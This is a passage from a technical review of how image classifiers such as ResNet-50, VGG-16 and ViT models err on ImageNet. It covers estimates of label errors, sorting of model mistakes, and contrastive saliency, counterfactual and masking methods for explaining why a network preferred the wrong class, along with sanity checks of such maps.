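ImageNet-A was much cleaner. Its makers chose classes that overlap little and hand-picked clear pictures of single objects. For Guo, one volunteer judged 200 of its images without seeing any model's answers and could decide on 140, of which 10% had a wrong label. This is no higher than the share in ImageNet as a whole, so the released set shows no sign of the enrichment. But the estimate is loose, because the share would be 7% if all 60 undecided images were labelled correctly and 37% if all were labelled wrongly.

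The remaining images had no relabelling to check against, so Guo also used the two model judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A label counted as wrong only when both rejected it. In the table, precision is the share of rejected labels that really are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that the judges rejected.

| Images | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation, random | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
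| ImageNet validation, survivors of screens | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, photographs from ImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 41% | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The first three rows use ReImageNet as the standard, and the last two use the volunteer's answers. The volunteer missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels in a control test, so the last two rows are less certain.

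The judges' precision was higher on screened images because half of those labels were wrong to begin with. The reported rates imply that the judges wrongly rejected about 11% of the correct labels on screened images and about 3% on random ones, so the higher precision does not mean that they handle hard pictures better. On ImageNet-A they caught only one of the 14 labels that the volunteer had rejected, so a low number of rejections by model judges is weak evidence that a set is clean.

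### Errors that remain after every valid class counts

Before Guo's study, Vasudevan and colleagues took a different approach and examined by hand every remaining error of one strong model, ViT-3B. It is a vision transformer with three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They tested it on 20,000 validation images for which experts had already recorded several valid classes, and it still made 676 apparent mistakes.

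A panel of five reviewed the 676 listed mistakes in two rounds. Nobody had judged 221 of the predictions before, because no earlier model had made them. The panel found the prediction correct or the label faulty in 140 of these cases. A closer look at the other 536 mistakes overturned another 158, leaving 378. In total, 298 of the 676 (44%) were correct or unclear predictions, or had faulty labels.

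Some of these decisions took considerable research. In one case the model answered "taxi" for a yellow car that had no other obvious sign of being a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of that city's taxis, and found the same car model and licence plate design.

The 44% understates label trouble in an ordinary list of errors, because the earlier experts had already removed many cases. If ViT-3B had the same top-1 accuracy on these 20,000 images as on the full set, it started with about 2,100 counted errors, and the earlier experts and the panel together overturned about 82% of them. Kisel and colleagues overturned a smaller share of EVA-02's counted errors, about 57%. Both figures include images with several valid classes as well as wrong labels, so they are naturally higher than Guo's 42% for BEiT v2.

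The panel's procedure probably favoured the model somewhat. Panel members saw the predicted class and its probability while judging each image, and they reviewed only answers counted as errors, so they never saw cases where the model repeated a wrong label. Still, results were similar elsewhere, with the panel overturning 47 of 100 sampled errors on ImageNetV2 and 92 of 198 new predictions by a second model, Greedy Soups.

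On one unusual group of images, the labels made a classifier look much less accurate than it was. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images that also appear in the training set as exact copies with different labels. ViT-3B matched the recorded class on only 42.5% of them, but it was right on 93.4% when any valid class counted.

The panel sorted the 378 upheld mistakes into four categories:

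- In 242 cases, the model confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. The panel called these fine-grained errors.
- In 54 cases, it gave the nearest available name to an object that has no ImageNet class, as with the chinchilla that it called a hamster.
- In 52 cases, the predicted object was absent and the model may have relied on its usual surroundings. These are spurious correlations.
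- In 30 cases, the object was an unusual example of its class and looked like something else.

The panel also rated about 41% of the mistakes as major, meaning that someone who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. It used these to build ImageNet-M, a set of 68 images on which at least three of four strong models make a major mistake. These images, too, were selected because models got them wrong, but people checked every label before release. A later model, CoCa, got 42 of the 68 right, so a better model could avoid most of these mistakes.

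Reviewing errors by hand is slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts them and ran it on 962 models. The program starts with the most forgivable explanations, removing errors that come from overlapping classes and then those where the predicted class is also valid but missing from the labels. This second kind accounts for up to 60% of a model's errors. The program then checks the remaining errors for each of the panel's four categories in turn and classifies whatever is left as a model failure.

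To identify fine-grained errors, the program uses 161 hand-made groups of classes that an untrained person might confuse. It classifies an error as a spurious correlation if the predicted class often appears in the same pictures as a class that is present, as "ski" does with "ski mask". More accurate models had a smaller proportion of unexplained failures, so their errors were milder.

Peychev and colleagues checked the program against the panel's 378 mistakes:

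| Panel's category | Panel's count | Same category from the program | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 25 |
| Object with no ImageNet class | 54 | 20 | 14 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 23 |
| Unusual example | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| All | 378 | 231 | 62 |

The program agrees well with the panel on fine-grained errors, which make up most of the total, but it matched the panel in only 7 of 52 cases of spurious correlation. A map that highlights the background would be most interesting for spurious correlations, so someone looking for these errors should not rely on the program's label alone. The last category is not an independent test, because the program takes its list of unusual images from the panel.

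### Confident errors are especially suspect

Errors that a model makes with high confidence seem natural candidates for an explanation map, but they are also more likely to be label errors. In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) collected all 84 MNIST test digits that a classifier had misclassified with at least 85% confidence. When they relabelled the digits by hand, they found that 60 had the wrong label and 24 were genuine errors.

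On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the classifier made 802 confident errors. The team relabelled up to ten per class, 93 in all, and found 42 wrong labels (45%). The share varied greatly between classes. All ten errors for ankle boots were genuine, but only one of the ten for sandals was. Because the team took equal numbers from most classes, the 45% is not an estimate for all 802 errors.

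In CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes, the program that draws each scene also records what is in it. The labels therefore cannot contain human mistakes, and selecting errors by confidence cannot fill the list with wrong labels. All 28 confident errors there were genuine mistakes by the classifier.

*BAYES-TREX* relied on its team's own judgement for the relabelling, with no second set of annotators, so the MNIST figure could shift by a few images. A larger check on ImageNet supports the same conclusion. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) flagged a label whenever two strong models disagreed with it, and annotators then examined 1,000 of the flagged images. The most confident disagreements had the highest share of label trouble, and the share fell steadily as less confident ones were added. Their definition of a label error is broader than Guo's because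 it includes pictures with several valid objects.

### Choosing which errors to map

The rate of label trouble among visualised errors therefore depends on how the errors are chosen. Among ten random errors by ResNet-50, about three will have a wrong label, and the chance that none does is about 4%. Among ten images that all 66 networks get wrong, the expected number of wrong labels is six. Choosing the errors with the highest confidence is likely to raise the rate too, but nobody has measured by how much for ResNet-50.

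Wrong labels also affect comparisons between models. Suppose a researcher draws paired maps for 100 errors by AlexNet and 100 by BEiT v2, and finds that BEiT v2's maps for the predicted class highlight real objects more often. BEiT v2 could be using evidence better, but its list would also contain about 42 wrong labels, compared with 18 in AlexNet's, and when a label is wrong, the predicted class often names the real object. Checking the labels and then mapping the same images for both models would better separate the two explanations.

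A researcher who wants genuine errors can first collect the images that many models get wrong, then verify their labels. Guo did this with the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks get wrong. According to both relabellings, 444 of them show only the recorded class. On these, 36 other models were right 44% of the time on average, compared with 22% on the unverified list. They were still wrong more than half the time, which leaves plenty of errors to map that faulty labels are unlikely to explain.

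## Finding what made the model prefer the wrong class

Once reviewers have confirmed that the recorded class is right and the predicted class is wrong, they can ask why the network scored the wrong class higher. A pair of maps gives only indirect evidence of this, because the same region can support both classes. For example, a spoonbill is a pink wading bird with a flat beak, and a map for "spoonbill" highlights its round pink body. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, point out that flamingos have the same colour and body shape. So the highlighted body cannot explain why a network preferred one bird to the other.

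They distinguish three questions about a prediction P: "Why P?", "What if not P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?", where Q is a rival class. For a photograph of a bullmastiff and a cat, the map for "Why bullmastiff?" marks the dog's face, and the map for "What if not bullmastiff?" marks the cat. The map for "Why bullmastiff, rather than boxer?", where the rival is another dog breed, marks the dog's heavy jowls as well as the cat.

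Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort such questions by two properties. A question is pointwise if it concerns one class ("Why a husky?") and contrastive if it names an alternative ("Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"). Either kind can concern single classes or whole groups, as in "Why a dog?". The same evidence can matter for one question and not another. Fur texture, for example, may separate a husky from a shih-tzu but do little to distinguish a dog from a cat. Paired maps answer two pointwise questions, whereas a counted error raises a contrastive one, namely why the model chose the predicted class (P) and not the recorded class (Q).

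### Mapping the difference between two scores

The simplest contrastive explanation maps the margin, which is the predicted class's score minus the recorded class's score. Softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so the other classes cancel out when one probability is divided by the other:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{pred}}}{p_{\text{rec}}} = s_{\text{pred}} - s_{\text{rec}}$$

The margin therefore depends only on the two classes being compared. In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, each score is the average of its map plus a bias. Subtracting one score from the other gives

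$$s_{\text{pred}} - s_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\left(M^{\text{pred}}_{ij} - M^{\text{rec}}_{ij}\right) + b_{\text{pred}} - b_{\text{rec}}$$

The four-cell example from earlier had no biases, and its scores were 3 for the predicted class and 2 for the recorded class. Its difference map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 0 \\ 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 12 & 0 \\ 0 & -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -16 & 0 \\ 0 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

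The values in the four cells add up to 4, so their average is 1, which equals the margin. The lower right cell favoured the predicted class by 20, and the upper left favoured the recorded class by 16.

Subtracting two finished pictures gives a different result, because the software has already removed the negative values and rescaled the rest. The table compares the options for the original example, where the recorded class has weights (3, −1), and for the variant with weights (5, −3), which also scores 2.

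| Recorded class's weights | Maps subtracted | Upper left | Lower right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | Complete | −16 | 20 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | Negative values removed | −12 | 16 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | Removed and rescaled | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| (5, −3) | Complete | −24 | 28 | 1 |
| (5, −3) | Negative values removed | −20 | 16 | −1 |
| (5, −3) | Removed and rescaled | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the average is still 1 only because both maps happened to lose a value of −4. In the fifth row, the average has the wrong sign, as if the model had preferred the recorded class. After rescaling, the two classes appear to tie.

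The difference map also helps when both patterns occupy the same cell. In that version of the example, the two finished maps were identical, but the complete maps had values of 20 and 16 in the upper-left cell. Their difference is 4 there and 0 elsewhere, which again averages 1. To separate the patterns, the user can split the margin by feature map instead of by location. The first pattern contributes 2 − 3 = −1 and the second contributes 3 − 1 = 2, so the second pattern accounts for the predicted class's lead.

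Grad-CAM can map the margin between the predicted and recorded classes with one backward pass, starting from the margin instead of a single score. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so each feature map receives the weight $\alpha_k^{\text{pred}} - \alpha_k^{\text{rec}}$. The negative cells are worth keeping because they show where the evidence favoured the recorded class. As with single-class maps, the map's average need not match the scores in the original VGG-16.

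### Contrastive maps built from the training loss

In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) present a method that takes an image, a trained network and a rival class Q. It weights the feature maps as Grad-CAM does, but with the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of a class score. The loss is the quantity that training reduces. For classifiers they use cross-entropy, which is $-\log p_Q$ when Q is the target class. The method does not retrain the network or change the image.

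Working out the gradient shows how close this is to a difference map. The weight of feature map $k$ is

$$\beta_k = \sum_c p_c\,\alpha_k^c - \alpha_k^Q$$

where $\alpha_k^c$ is the Grad-CAM weight for class $c$. With only two classes, this reduces to $p_P(\alpha_k^P - \alpha_k^Q)$, the difference map multiplied by the probability of the predicted class. In the four-cell example that probability is 73%, so the cells become about −11.7 and 14.6, in the same proportion as −16 and 20.

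With more than two classes, the recorded class is compared with a mixture of all the others. If the predicted class has a probability of 0.4, the recorded class 0.1 and the remaining classes 0.5 in total, the predicted class supplies less than half of the weight set against the recorded class. For an uncertain error like this, the margin shows more clearly why one class beat another.

In the spoonbill photograph, the map for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlights the neck, because flamingos have a longer, S-shaped one. The map for "bullmastiff rather than boxer" highlights the snout, and the one for "convertible rather than coupé" highlights the roof. The choice of contrasting class matters only when the classes are similar. Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 contrasts for the bullmastiff, and most, including "golf ball" and "minibus", highlighted the dog's face. A contrastive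 map for an error between very different classes may therefore look much like an ordinary map.

These examples are only pictures, with no measurements, and Prabhushankar and colleagues did not try the method on a collection of errors. A person who knows both birds would look at the neck, so a map that marks the neck seems right whether or not the network used it. Testing whether the network used it requires changing that part of the image and checking how the class scores change.

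### Replacing features until the answer changes

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, explain a misclassification with a counterfactual, which is an edit that makes the network give the recorded class. Their method edits the output of the last convolutional layer, using features from real photographs, rather than generating a new image. The inputs are the trained network, the misclassified image, its recorded class and 20 other images that the network classified correctly.

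The program begins by estimating how much each position in the feature map contributes to the prediction. It dampens the features around one position $k$ and measures how far the network's output $f$ falls:

$$s_k = f(h) - f\big(h \odot (1 - G_k)\big), \qquad G_k(i,j) = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $h$ is the feature map, $d$ is the distance from cell $(i,j)$ to position $k$, and $\sigma$ is 0.8. The feature at the centre disappears, and its immediate neighbours keep about 54% of their strength. Zhang and colleagues call the result an approximate Shapley value, although it measures only the effect of removing one position while everything else is present.

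The program then takes the position with the largest contribution and looks for a replacement among the most influential features of the 20 other images. It chooses the candidate that maximises

$$\text{similarity}(\text{old feature}, \text{candidate}) + \log p_{\text{rec}}$$

where $p_{\text{rec}}$ is the probability of the correct class after the replacement. The similarity term favours replacing a head with another head, for example. The program repeats these steps until the answer is correct or it has made 100 attempts.

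Two maps summarise the edit. If $h^{(0)}$ is the original feature map and $h^*$ the edited one, they are

$$\Delta M_{\text{inv}} = s^{(0)} \cdot \frac{\text{ReLU}(h^{(0)} - h^*)}{\sum \text{ReLU}(h^{(0)} - h^*)}, \qquad \Delta M_{\text{dom}} = s^* \cdot \frac{\text{ReLU}(h^* - h^{(0)})}{\sum \text{ReLU}(h^* - h^{(0)})}$$

where $s^{(0)}$ and $s^*$ are the contributions before and after the edit. Zhang and colleagues call the regions in the left-hand map "invariant" and describe them as features that kept supporting the wrong class. Those in the right-hand map are "dominant" and support the correct class. In one example the network had labelled a cactus wren as *Geococcyx*, the roadrunner genus. The invariant region was the head and the dominant region was the feet.

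The formula does not quite match the word "invariant", because the left-hand map shows what the edit took away, not what stayed the same. If the edit lowers a feature from 4 to 1, the left-hand map has a positive difference of 3 there. If a feature stays at 4, the difference is 0 in both maps, so neither map shows it, however strongly it supports the wrong class.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the method on 200 bird species and a set of dog breeds, using 500 images for insertion and deletion tests, which reveal or remove the highlighted pixels step by step and measure how the class score changes. With ResNet-50 on the birds, the method scored 43.0% for insertion, where higher is better, against 36.4% for Grad-CAM. For deletion, where lower is better, it scored 10.3% in one table and 9.3% in another for the same setting, against 18.6% for Grad-CAM. With VGG-16 on the birds, however, a competing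 method called FG-CAM scored higher for insertion, at 39.3% against 34.3% for the new method.

Generating an explanation took 5.2 seconds on one graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often 100 replacements were too few. A high success rate would also be hard to interpret, because the program selects features partly by how much they raise the correct class's probability.

### Hiding and revealing parts of the image

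Insertion and deletion tests apply to any map that ranks regions. In a deletion test, the software removes the highest-ranked region, then the next, and records the probability of a chosen class after each step. Suppose an image has four equal regions and the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The average after removal is 0.15. If another order gave 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, the average would be 0.45. The first order is better because the regions that most affected the answer came earlier. An insertion test starts with an empty or blurred picture and adds regions in ranked order, so a high average is better.

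In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on misclassified images. For each of three classifiers, they collected 2,000 such images from the ImageNet validation set and divided each image into 50 regions. They then ranked the regions twice, once for the predicted class and once for the recorded class.

Their method searches for the ranking directly. For a set of regions $S$, it adds the class's probability when only $S$ is visible to the loss of probability when $S$ is hidden:

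$$F(S) = p(\text{only } S) + 1 - p(\text{all except } S)$$

A greedy search tries every remaining region at each step and keeps the one that raises this total most. PhaseWin saves time by scanning all the regions only occasionally. After each scan it keeps the best region, sorts the others into promising, deferred and discarded, and retests only a few promising ones before the next scan. The table shows results for ResNet-101, a larger version of ResNet-50. "Gradient" ranks regions by the plain gradient of the score, and RISE averages the effects of thousands of random masks.

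| Method | Insertion, predicted class | Deletion, predicted class | Insertion, recorded class | Deletion, recorded class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| RISE | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Greedy search | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| PhaseWin | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

PhaseWin came close to the greedy search while running the network 987 times per image for the predicted class, instead of 1,738. The scores for the two classes are not comparable because the recorded class had less probability to lose, which makes its deletion score low for any method. The search methods also have an advantage because they optimise nearly the same quantity that the tests measure.

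As PhaseWin added regions of the misclassified images, the recorded class's probability peaked at 0.61 on average. On the complete images, that probability must have been below 0.5, because another class came first. The peaks could average 0.61 only if the recorded class rose above 0.5 on at least 22% of the images, and a class with a probability above 0.5 is always the predicted class. So for at least 440 of the 2,000 errors, ResNet-101 would have predicted the recorded class if part of the image had been hidden.

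Some of those changes may not be improvements. Gu and colleagues collected the errors at random and did not check the labels, so some labels are probably wrong. The search may also have found combinations of regions that produce a high score only because the rest of the picture is missing.

A ranking for one class still does not test the contrast between two. Elisha and colleagues therefore follow the gap between two probabilities during deletion. Their score, with the class names adapted to a counted error, is

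$$\text{CCS} = \text{AUC}_\alpha\big[p_{\text{rec}}(x_\alpha) - p_{\text{pred}}(x_\alpha)\big]$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the image after the software has blacked out the share $\alpha$ of pixels that a contrastive map marks most strongly. The share rises from 10% to 90%, and AUC is the area under the resulting curve. If the map has found what favoured the predicted class, hiding it should move the gap towards the recorded class.

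Iterated integrated attributions (IIA), which combines gradients from several layers, scored 25.1 on ImageNet with ResNet-50, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients. Three of the study's four authors had helped to develop IIA, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study treated each network's top answer as correct and used the highest-scoring similar class as the rival, so it did not test errors.

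### Erasing concepts instead of pixels

Hiding one region of an image can remove several clues at once. Hiding a truck's cab, for example, removes its colour, windows and shape. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead remove named concepts from the embedding, the network's internal summary of the image.

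They find a direction for each concept by giving CLIP's text encoder sentences about it. A linear map translates between CLIP's embeddings and those of the classifier under study. One of their methods erases concepts by changing the embedding $z$ to

$$r = z - C\,G^{+}(C^{\top}z - t), \qquad G = C^{\top}C$$

Here the columns of $C$ are the concept directions, and $G^{+}$ is a generalised inverse that accounts for overlap between these directions. The vector $t$ holds 0 for each concept to be erased and the original strength for each of the others. For a single direction of length 1, the formula subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along that direction. For example, if the concept direction is (0, 1), an embedding of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0).

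The program then searches for two kinds of concept sets. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the network's answer when the program erases everything else. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the answer. Both must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the set would have the same effect. Suppose that a network calls a truck a car, and that erasing either "road" or "wheel" alone doesn't change the answer but erasing both does. "Road" and "wheel" together are then a contrastive explanation. A set that also included "sky" would not be minimal.

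"Contrastive" is meant more weakly here than in a comparison of two classes, because the new answer may be any other class. Erasing those concepts could change the wrong answer "car" to the equally wrong "plane". Someone who wants to know why the model chose "car" over "truck" has to keep only the sets whose erasure changes the answer to "truck".

Canizales and colleagues studied groups of images with the same error, such as satellite pictures of lakes that a network labelled "pasture". A single image can have hundreds or thousands of minimal explanations. But in each of the four groups they examined most closely, two of errors and two of correct answers, at least one erasure method produced a set of five or fewer explanations that covered every image. Explanations with one or two concepts tended to apply to more images than longer ones. An explanation that recurs across images is better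 evidence of a systematic fault than one found in a single image.

The names of the concepts also need checking. For satellite pictures of water that CLIP labelled as forest, one of the most common explanations combined "smoke", "rat" and "duck". A rat is too small to see in satellite pictures at that scale, so the direction for "rat" presumably overlaps with something else in the embedding.

The abductive explanations also rely on the assumption that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original answer, which lets the program avoid testing every combination of concepts. Canizales and colleagues tested this assumption by restoring random concepts. For rivers that a ResNet-18 had labelled as annual crops, the answer stayed the same in only 53% of the tests, compared with 65% for misclassified trucks and 99% for the lakes. They prove that the contrastive explanations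 do not need the assumption.

### Locating the filters behind an error

In *Where do Models go Wrong?*, Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) first look for the faulty parts of the network, then for the parts of the picture that trigger them. They call the method parameter-space saliency. Parameters are the numbers a network learns, and in a convolutional network most of them belong to filters.

For an image $x$ with recorded class $y$, the method computes how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to each parameter $\theta_i$ and averages the result over the set $\alpha_k$ of parameters in filter $k$:

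$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i \in \alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|, \qquad \hat{s}_k = \frac{\bar{s}_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The second step compares the filter's value on an image with its average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over the validation set. Filters in early layers have large gradients on almost every image, so without this step they would always be at the top of the list. If a filter's average is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.1, a value of 0.5 on one image gives it a score of 3.

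Because the loss depends on the recorded class, the label has to be right. If a network correctly answers "suspension bridge" for a photograph labelled "pier", the method identifies the filters that most need to change for the network to give the wrong answer.

Levin and colleagues tested the ranking by switching off filters in ResNet-50 for every misclassified image in the validation set. Switching off the 100 highest-ranked filters reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters. Switching off about 30 filters corrected the most answers, changing the prediction to the recorded class for 12% of the images. Switching off more also removed useful evidence. Switching off random filters corrected fewer answers, and switching off even the lowest-ranked filters corrected some.

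In another test, they adjusted filters instead of removing them. They took a single training step on a misclassified image and let only selected filters change. Updating the top 150 filters, about 0.6% of the total, corrected the image as often as updating the whole network. It also helped with similar errors on ImageNetV2 images not used in the training step, and helped more than updating random filters did.

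"Similar" here means two images have similar filter scores. The nearest neighbours of an error usually involved the same two classes, sometimes in reverse. For example, the neighbours of a Great Pyrenees labelled as a kuvasz, another white breed, were other dogs with the same confusion. Another group contained photographs of beagles and basset hounds that were taken from above or didn't show the legs, and leg length is a major difference between the breeds. Levin and colleagues looked only at neighbours that the network had misclassified, so the test does not show how many correct answers the update would turn into errors.

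#### A shark labelled as a killer whale

To link the chosen filters to parts of the picture, Levin and colleagues multiply those filters' scores by 100 and find the pixels that, if changed, would move the actual scores towards the exaggerated ones. In a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 had labelled "killer whale", the pixels linked to the ten highest-ranked filters lay mainly on a seal and a boat.

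The seal was an obvious possible cause of the error because it looks a little like a killer whale. Masking it lowered the probability of "killer whale" but didn't change the answer. Masking the marked areas, which included the boat, changed the answer to "great white shark". Masking unmarked areas raised the network's confidence in the wrong class. When the team pasted the seal and boat into 40 other photographs of great white sharks, the probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by an average of 3.75%.

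Levin and colleagues suggest that the network may associate a sea animal together with a man-made structure with killer whales, which often appear near such structures in ImageNet. A Grad-CAM map for "killer whale" mainly highlighted the shark, so it would have drawn attention away from the boat.

They then searched for other errors in which masking the most strongly marked 5% of pixels raised confidence in the recorded class by at least 25%. The examples they show fall into several types:

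- The network named another object in the picture.
- Features of the main object misled it, such as a dog's ears or the spots on a ray.
- Features of the background misled it.
- The label was wrong and the network's answer was better.

They give no counts for these types, and they selected only errors that masking helped. A larger test supports the masking result. On misclassified images with a box around the labelled object, masking the marked pixels outside the box raised the probability of the recorded class and lowered that of the predicted class. Masking the same number of random pixels outside the box had no statistically significant effect.

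### What a successful repair proves

A successful repair proves that a particular change to a particular image or network is enough to change the answer. This is stronger evidence than a map alone, because someone has altered the suspected cause and observed an effect. However, the altered part may not have been the original cause.

One error can have several repairs. In the first four-cell example, weakening the second pattern to less than 80% of its strength makes the recorded class win, but so does strengthening only the first pattern by more than 25%. The error could be due to too much evidence for one class or too little for the other, and each repair would seem to confirm a different explanation. The hundreds of minimal concept sets for a single image are the same problem on a larger scale.

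When two classes have close scores, almost any change may reverse their order, which probably explains why switching off random or low-ranked filters corrected some of ResNet-50's errors. A correction is therefore evidence of what caused the error only if comparable changes fail more often. A mask, for example, should be compared with another of the same size placed elsewhere in the image.

The change may also introduce new evidence. Few training photographs contain black patches, and the network may respond to a patch's edges and shape. Zhang and colleagues use blurred pixels in their deletion tests partly to keep the images closer to real ones. Elisha and colleagues tried blur and noise as well as black and found similar trends. This suggests that their comparison of methods doesn't depend much on the kind of mask, but the network may still change its answer for a single image under one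 kind of mask and not another.

Edits inside the network can have the same side effect. SpLiCE, one of the erasure methods Canizales and colleagues tried, rebuilds the embedding from a small number of concepts. With VGG-19, the rebuilt embedding often changed the prediction before they had erased anything, so they dropped SpLiCE for that network.

A repair also cannot confirm that the label is correct. In one of Levin and colleagues' examples, masking 5% of the pixels produced the recorded class, but the label was wrong, so the "correction" made the prediction worse.

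The shark photograph is more convincing than most single repairs because several tests support the same explanation. Masking other parts of the image did not help, and pasting the suspected objects into other shark photographs shifted the network's predictions towards killer whale. However, Levin and colleagues do not report pasting in an unrelated object of the same size as a control. They suggest that the network responds to the combination of seal and boat, but pasting each separately would test whether it responds mainly to the boat.

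## How a convincing map can mislead about a mistake

Masking and pasting objects takes effort, so an analyst may stop once a pair of maps looks right. But a map can look right for reasons that have little to do with the mistake.

### Any class gets a map

Selvaraju and colleagues read the well-placed "boxer" map in the altered dog-and-cat photograph as a sign of robustness. That is fair if the map is meant to locate the dog, but the map does little to explain why VGG-16 classified the photograph as "airliner".

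The margin between "airliner" and "boxer" was about 46 points. In a more typical error, where the predicted class has a probability of 0.4 and the recorded class 0.1, the margin is 1.4 points. The map for the recorded class can be equally well placed in both cases.

The alteration also reversed which of the two animals was more probable. "Boxer" had been two to four times as probable as "tiger cat", depending on the version of the paper. Afterwards "tiger cat" was about 6,000 times as probable as "boxer". Both maps still marked the right animals, so the marked locations did not reveal the reversal.

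The probability of "boxer" fell almost to zero, but softmax can cause such a drop even if the class's score stays the same. In the four-cell example, adding a third class with a score of 50 would reduce the recorded class's probability to about $10^{-21}$ without changing its map. The probabilities alone do not show how much of the drop in VGG-16 happened this way.

A map that highlights the right region for the recorded class also doesn't show why the network chose a different class. In the altered photograph, the network did so because of a change to the pixels that nobody could see, not because of either animal.

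The later version of the paper adds maps for "airliner" and "space shuttle", neither of which is in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues say a rival method highlights arbitrary regions for absent classes and that Grad-CAM typically does not, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

Printing the scores beside the maps removes much of this risk. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients, so that the map marks evidence against a class. In the four-cell example, the recorded class's values of 12 and −4 become −12 and 4, and the finished map marks the lower right cell.

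### The same map for a husky and a flute

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two maps of the same photograph of a dog. One presents the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. The maps show where the dog is, but not how the network could treat the dog as evidence for a musical instrument.

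This is a single picture, and Rudin does not estimate how often such pairs occur. Maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" differ because the two animals are in different places. The husky example is closer to the harder kind of counted error, in which both classes are candidate labels for the same object.

Rudin also objects to showing a map only for the correct class. If the maps for all classes were identical, the one for the correct class would still look sensible, even if the model were always wrong. Showing maps for both classes in a counted error partly answers this objection, but the two classes often resemble each other, so a reader may find it natural that their maps coincide. A third map, for a class that nobody would defend as a label for the picture, is a better control. If the map for "flute" also covers the dog, the map for "husky" may show only that the dog is the most prominent thing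 in the picture.

Rudin's remedy is to build models whose reasoning people can follow directly, but that does not help someone who has to investigate an existing network. Splitting the margin by feature map, as described earlier, recovers part of the missing information if someone can work out what each feature responds to.

### Maps that survive the destruction of the network

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down, and redrew the map after each step. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ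 from those of a network trained on the real labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. After training on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as supporting evidence.

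The problem with integrated gradients was harder to see. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the ranking of the pixels by their signed values lost all correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The map no longer showed the same pixels as supporting or opposing the class, and a reader looking at the outline could easily have missed this.

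Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) repeated the weight test on VGG-16 in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. Guided backpropagation and several related methods were again insensitive to the higher layers. The researchers cite a proof that, as the signal travels down through the layers, these methods converge to a rank-1 matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same pattern. Different signals at the top therefore give the same picture apart from its strength, which helps to explain why guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for a dog and a cat.

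Guided Grad-CAM has the same problem because its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls both guided methods "essentially edge detectors". Plain Grad-CAM maps would therefore have been safer to read for the four published VGG-16 errors than the Guided Grad-CAM pictures.

Even Grad-CAM succeeded only partly. Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures. On this measure, Grad-CAM maps from the partly randomised ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as the guided maps did. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which may give them a high SSIM even when the bright region moves.

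Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images produced some of these failures. If a picture shows one centred object, even a random network may respond mainly to that object, and a correct map for the trained network will mark it too. The two maps then agree without any fault in the method. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks that the same image could belong to:

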